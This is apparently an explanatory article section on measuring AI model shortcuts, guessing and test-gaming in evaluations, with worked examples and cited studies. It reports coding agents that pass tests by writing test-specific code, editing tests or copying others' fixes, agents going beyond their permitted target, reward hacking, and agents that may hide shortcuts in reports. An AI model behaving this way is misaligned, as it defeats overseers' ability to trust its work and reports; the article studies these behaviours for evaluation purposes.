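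Models still often fail at long exact procedures. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. One of their failure categories, solutions that end too early, would include both truncated answers and deliberate stops. In Pushkin and Abbé's checkers test, GPT-5.2 at low effort failed completely with 15 checkers on each side when it answered one move at a time without voting, but succeeded every time with the overlapping plans. Failure at a given size can therefore depend as much on the procedure used to run the model as on the model itself.

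A collapse on such puzzles also does not predict failure on other hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple paper appeared.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence about tools. In its task, a hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single digit. The rule consists of many terms, each of which is 1 when certain digits in the row are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1. The model gets the terms found so far and some new examples, and has to find the next term. It must calculate every known term for each example and remove their combined effect, so the amount of calculation grows with the number of known terms.

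Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, sooner in small models than in frontier ones. Koplow and colleagues saw no collapse when the models could write and run code. The models always received the correct earlier terms, so mistakes from previous rounds can't explain the collapse. They may have made a mistake in the long calculation, or abandoned it and guessed. Sorting their responses with the four checks above would help to tell which.

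## Shortcuts, guesses and declining to answer

If the longest option on a multiple-choice test is usually right, a model can score well by picking it. This is a *shortcut*, a method that earns marks without the skill the test is meant to measure.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the longest option is right on 60% of them. Model G answers every question from what it knows and gets 72 right. Model H does this on 40 questions and gets 36 right, then picks the longest option on the other 60 and gets another 36 right. Both score 72%. If the examiner rewrites the options so that length no longer matters, model G still scores 72, but the shortcut now works only a quarter of the time and model H drops to 51. The expected fall is

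share of responses that use the shortcut × (its accuracy before the change − its accuracy after),

which is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.25), or 21 points. The frequency of a shortcut therefore helps to predict how much a change in conditions will hurt. The prediction also needs an estimate of how badly the shortcut will do, and it fails if the model notices the change and switches methods.

### Brute force and insight in brainteasers

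Some valid methods stop working when a problem gets bigger. One is *brute force*, which means trying possibilities until one fits. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Creativity or Brute Force?* by giving seven models, all now old, about 250 of the hardest mathematics puzzles and 250 of the hardest logic puzzles from a puzzle website.

In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have at most a million dollars. The clues imply that the ratio of Sandy's amount to Sue's is 5 to 7 and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out the ratio, then searched the possible amounts until it found $384,615 and $538,461. When told to avoid brute force, it wrote an equation for moving the digit and solved it in a few lines.

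There are 142,857 pairs of amounts in that ratio, which a computer can easily check. If the limit were a trillion dollars, there would be more than 140 billion pairs, but the equation would give the second solution, $384,615,384,615 and $538,461,538,461, with hardly any extra work.

Han and colleagues had o3 label every solution as brute force or not. They compared an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning with a prompt that threatened to give no credit for brute force. These are the results for the four strongest models on the mathematics puzzles:

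| Model | Brute force, ordinary prompt | Correct | Brute force, prompt against it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 58.0% | 38.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 66.0% | 20.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 66.8% | 17.6% | 70.2% |
| o3 | 13.0% | 79.6% | 6.3% | 79.6% |

By the same judge's labels, the human solutions on the website used brute force on 13.2% of the puzzles.

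The prompt halved o3's use of brute force without changing its accuracy, which suggests that o3 often used brute force by default when it could have solved the problem another way. But the percentages leave out empty responses. They are consistent with 199 labelled responses to the ordinary prompt and 189 to the modified one. If the ten additional missing responses had all used brute force, the rate under the modified prompt would be 11% and most of the drop would disappear.

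The label also depends on what the model writes. OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning trace, so o3 could find an answer by searching and then present a tidy derivation, and the threat of no credit could encourage this. o3 also judged its own solutions. Han and colleagues checked how it marked answers as right or wrong on 20 responses from each model and found no mistakes, but that check did not test whether o3 can recognise brute force.

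Two other results suggest that models fall back on brute force when they lack the insight. They used it more often on puzzles whose human solution they couldn't summarise accurately. They also did worse on logic puzzles with simple clues and a huge number of possible arrangements than on puzzles with complicated clues and few arrangements, although people rated the two kinds about equally hard. Brute force works only on the puzzles with few arrangements. However, the puzzles with many arrangements also need longer chains of deduction, which Han and colleagues accept could explain the difference.

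### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests. Every model did better than chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a grade-school science test whose questions usually have four options.

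Reasoning before answering helped less when models were given only the answer options than when they were also given the question. It raised accuracy significantly in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test with the options alone, and in 25 with the question included (the paper also gives this second figure as 27). A higher effort setting made GPT-5 Mini's reasoning traces longer but barely improved its accuracy on the options alone.

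To find out how the models did it, the researchers read 180 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, including both right and wrong answers. They found five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options;
- ruling out options that are false in themselves;
- noticing what some options have in common;
- guessing the missing question and answering it;
- using a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number.

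Only the last of these predicted a wrong answer. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question isn't always a flaw, because most of these strategies use knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

That seems right for a test of science knowledge. A model that can work out from four options that the question is about renewable energy knows something about energy. But the strategy depends on having options, which people rarely provide when they ask a chatbot a question. The researchers also can't rule out that the models remembered some questions from training, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

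The strategies come from written traces, which may not reflect how the model chose. The traces passed several checks, and another model could predict the chosen answer from them more than 90% of the time, but a made-up justification could pass that check too.

Editing the options is a better test. In one case, Gemini had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. It picked the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was right, since the question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also right but belongs in a kitchen, Gemini picked the glass bottle. This is only one question, but making the same kind of edit to every question where a model seems to use a superficial cue would show how often the answer depends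 on the cue.

### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

Success for a coding agent usually means passing automatic tests. An agent can pass them by writing code that works only for the tested cases, changing the tests, or finding someone else's solution. In the software repair study described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often found someone else's solution, especially at higher effort. A log can show that an agent opened a fix, but not whether it would have solved the task without it.

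*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a related measure. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This measure differs from a rate of test-gaming, because an agent can write code that only fits the tests without going beyond its permitted target. GPT-6 Astra's true rate may also be slightly above zero, since a rare behaviour might not appear in a sample.

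It also doesn't settle how later versions behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the score's designers didn't intend. He describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is a reviewer's impression, not based on a count.

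One way to measure test-gaming is to hold back a second set of tests. Suppose an agent passes the visible tests on 80 of 100 tasks and passes the hidden ones on 68 of those 80. The other 12 solutions may involve test-gaming, but some may just contain ordinary bugs. If reviewers read the code and find that 5 of the 12 work only for the cases in the visible tests, the rate of test-gaming is 5% of all tasks, or about 6% of apparent successes. Counting all 12 would more than double the rate. The hidden tests can also miss some test-gaming, so the reviewed rate may be too low.

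Another way to measure gaming is to use tasks that have no honest solution, for example because the tests contradict the instructions. A model that passes must have gamed the tests, so nobody has to interpret its code. But the rate applies only to impossible tasks, and a model that games half of them might game almost no ordinary ones.

### When a guess is worthwhile

Whether a model should answer, guess or decline depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when

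p > c / (1 + c).

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, any chance of being right justifies an answer. Accuracy-only tests work this way, so declining can lower a model's score but never raise it. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. That threshold rises to 80% with a 4-point penalty and about 89% with an 8-point penalty.

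*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, against this standard. The models answered graduate-level science questions with four options. The prompt stated the points for each outcome and told the models to score as high as possible. For comparison, they faced a plain gamble in which one of four boxes held a prize. The table shows how often the models declined.

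| Points for right, wrong | Chance needed to justify answering | Declined science questions | Declined the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Above 0% | 1–2% | 0% |
| 8, −1 | 11% | 3–6% | 0–5% |
| 4, −1 | 20% | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| 1, −4 | 80% | 4–16% | 98–100% |
| 1, −8 | 89% | 5–22% | 97–100% |
| 0, −1 | Never worthwhile | 6–42% | 93–99% |

In the gamble, the chance of winning is 25%, and the models nearly always made the right choice. On the science questions, they adjusted in the right direction but far too little. Judging from their scores, they got 52% to 57% right when they had to answer every question. A model that knew exactly which of its answers were wrong would therefore have declined 43% to 48% of the questions, about twice as many as the most cautious model did at a penalty of 8.

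At that penalty, these three models and three smaller ones averaged about −3.5 points per question, whereas declining every question would have scored zero.

The researchers read 100 responses to the science questions and found that only 4 calculated the expected score, compared with 95 of 100 in the gamble. One science response included a confidence estimate of 95% and the conclusion that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain. But at that confidence, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

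The researchers conclude that the models could do the calculation but failed to combine it with answering the question. Separating the steps helped, as this explanation predicts. Asking for an answer, the model's confidence and the decision in three separate requests, in that order, raised the average from −3.5 to −1.3. That is still worse than declining every question, so overconfidence is probably part of the cause. A model that wrongly believes it is 95% sure of an answer can follow the rule perfectly and still answer too often. The gamble couldn't reveal overconfidence because the chance of finding the prize is known to be one in four.

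### Guessing rates and what they divide by

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions covered 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models and now uses an updated version of the test. Each right answer adds a point to the overall score, each wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

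The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which it describes as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

These are the rates from that page and from two announcements in autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

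| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium, but the gap between the Gemini models and the others is far too large for effort to explain easily.

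It is tempting to read 59% as meaning that GPT-6.2 Astra gives wrong answers to 59% of questions. But right answers aren't in the denominator, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 8 | 36 |
| Guessing rate | 12 / 20 = 60% | 24 / 60 = 40% |
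| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 12 / 92 = 13% | 24 / 64 = 38% |
| Right minus wrong | 68 | 16 |

Model K has the lower guessing rate but gives twice as many wrong answers. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs the percentage of wrong answers. The guessing rate is more useful for predicting what a model will do when it is given a question it can't answer.

Model J is plausible. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score on the test, 67, and got 79% of all the questions right. The difference implies it got about 12% wrong, which gives a guessing rate of roughly 57%.

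A model can have a high guessing rate even if it answers only when its chance of being right is above the 50% threshold. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and it answers them all. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong and declines none, so its guessing rate is 100%. Answering was still the better choice on every question, and the model scores 20 points, where declining them all would have scored zero. To find out whether a model answers below the threshold, a researcher has to estimate its chance of being right on each question, for example by asking the question many times.

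The rate is also an imprecise measure of guessing. It includes errors the model was confident about, such as a misremembered date, and excludes guesses that happen to be right. Different models fail on different questions, so comparing two models only on the questions that neither got right would at least give them the same denominator.

Rates from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy and added others, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 51% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the new version may come partly from the change in questions.

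Companies also use the same name for different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Neither figure can measure the same thing as the 51%.

### Habit, mistake or intention

How often a behaviour occurs doesn't establish whether the model intended it. An agent whose code works only for the tested cases may have set out to fool the tests, misunderstood the task, or copied a pattern that often earned rewards in training. All three can produce identical code, so reading more of the same responses won't distinguish them, but changing the incentives or the instructions can help.

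One way to find out why an agent games tests is to remove the reward for passing them. Suppose an agent games the visible tests on 12 of 100 tasks, and the researcher then tells it that those tests won't count towards its score. If the number falls to 1, the agent was probably responding to the score. If it stays at 12, the cause is more likely habit or misunderstanding.

A second change is to forbid the shortcut and give the agent an alternative, such as reporting that the task can't be done. An agent that then stops gaming the tests must have been able to recognise the shortcut and avoid it. If it carries on, the researcher can ask it to review another agent's code that takes the same shortcut. An agent that spots the shortcut there but keeps using it is unlikely to be doing so out of ignorance.

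The researcher can also check what the agent reports about its work. In some runs, the researcher would tell the agent that a person will read the code, and in others that only the test results matter. If the agent admits the shortcut when it expects a reader but leaves it out when only the tests matter, it is adapting its report to the audience, which an honest misunderstanding wouldn't explain.

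To test guessing, the natural thing to vary is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that takes its chance of being right into account should decline more often as the penalty rises, starting with the questions on which its answers vary from run to run. If it declines more often on all questions equally, it has become more cautious without using information about its own reliability. If it declines no more often than before, it may be overconfident or may be ignoring the penalty. Asking for its confidence separately, as in the three-request version of the science test, would help distinguish these two explanations.
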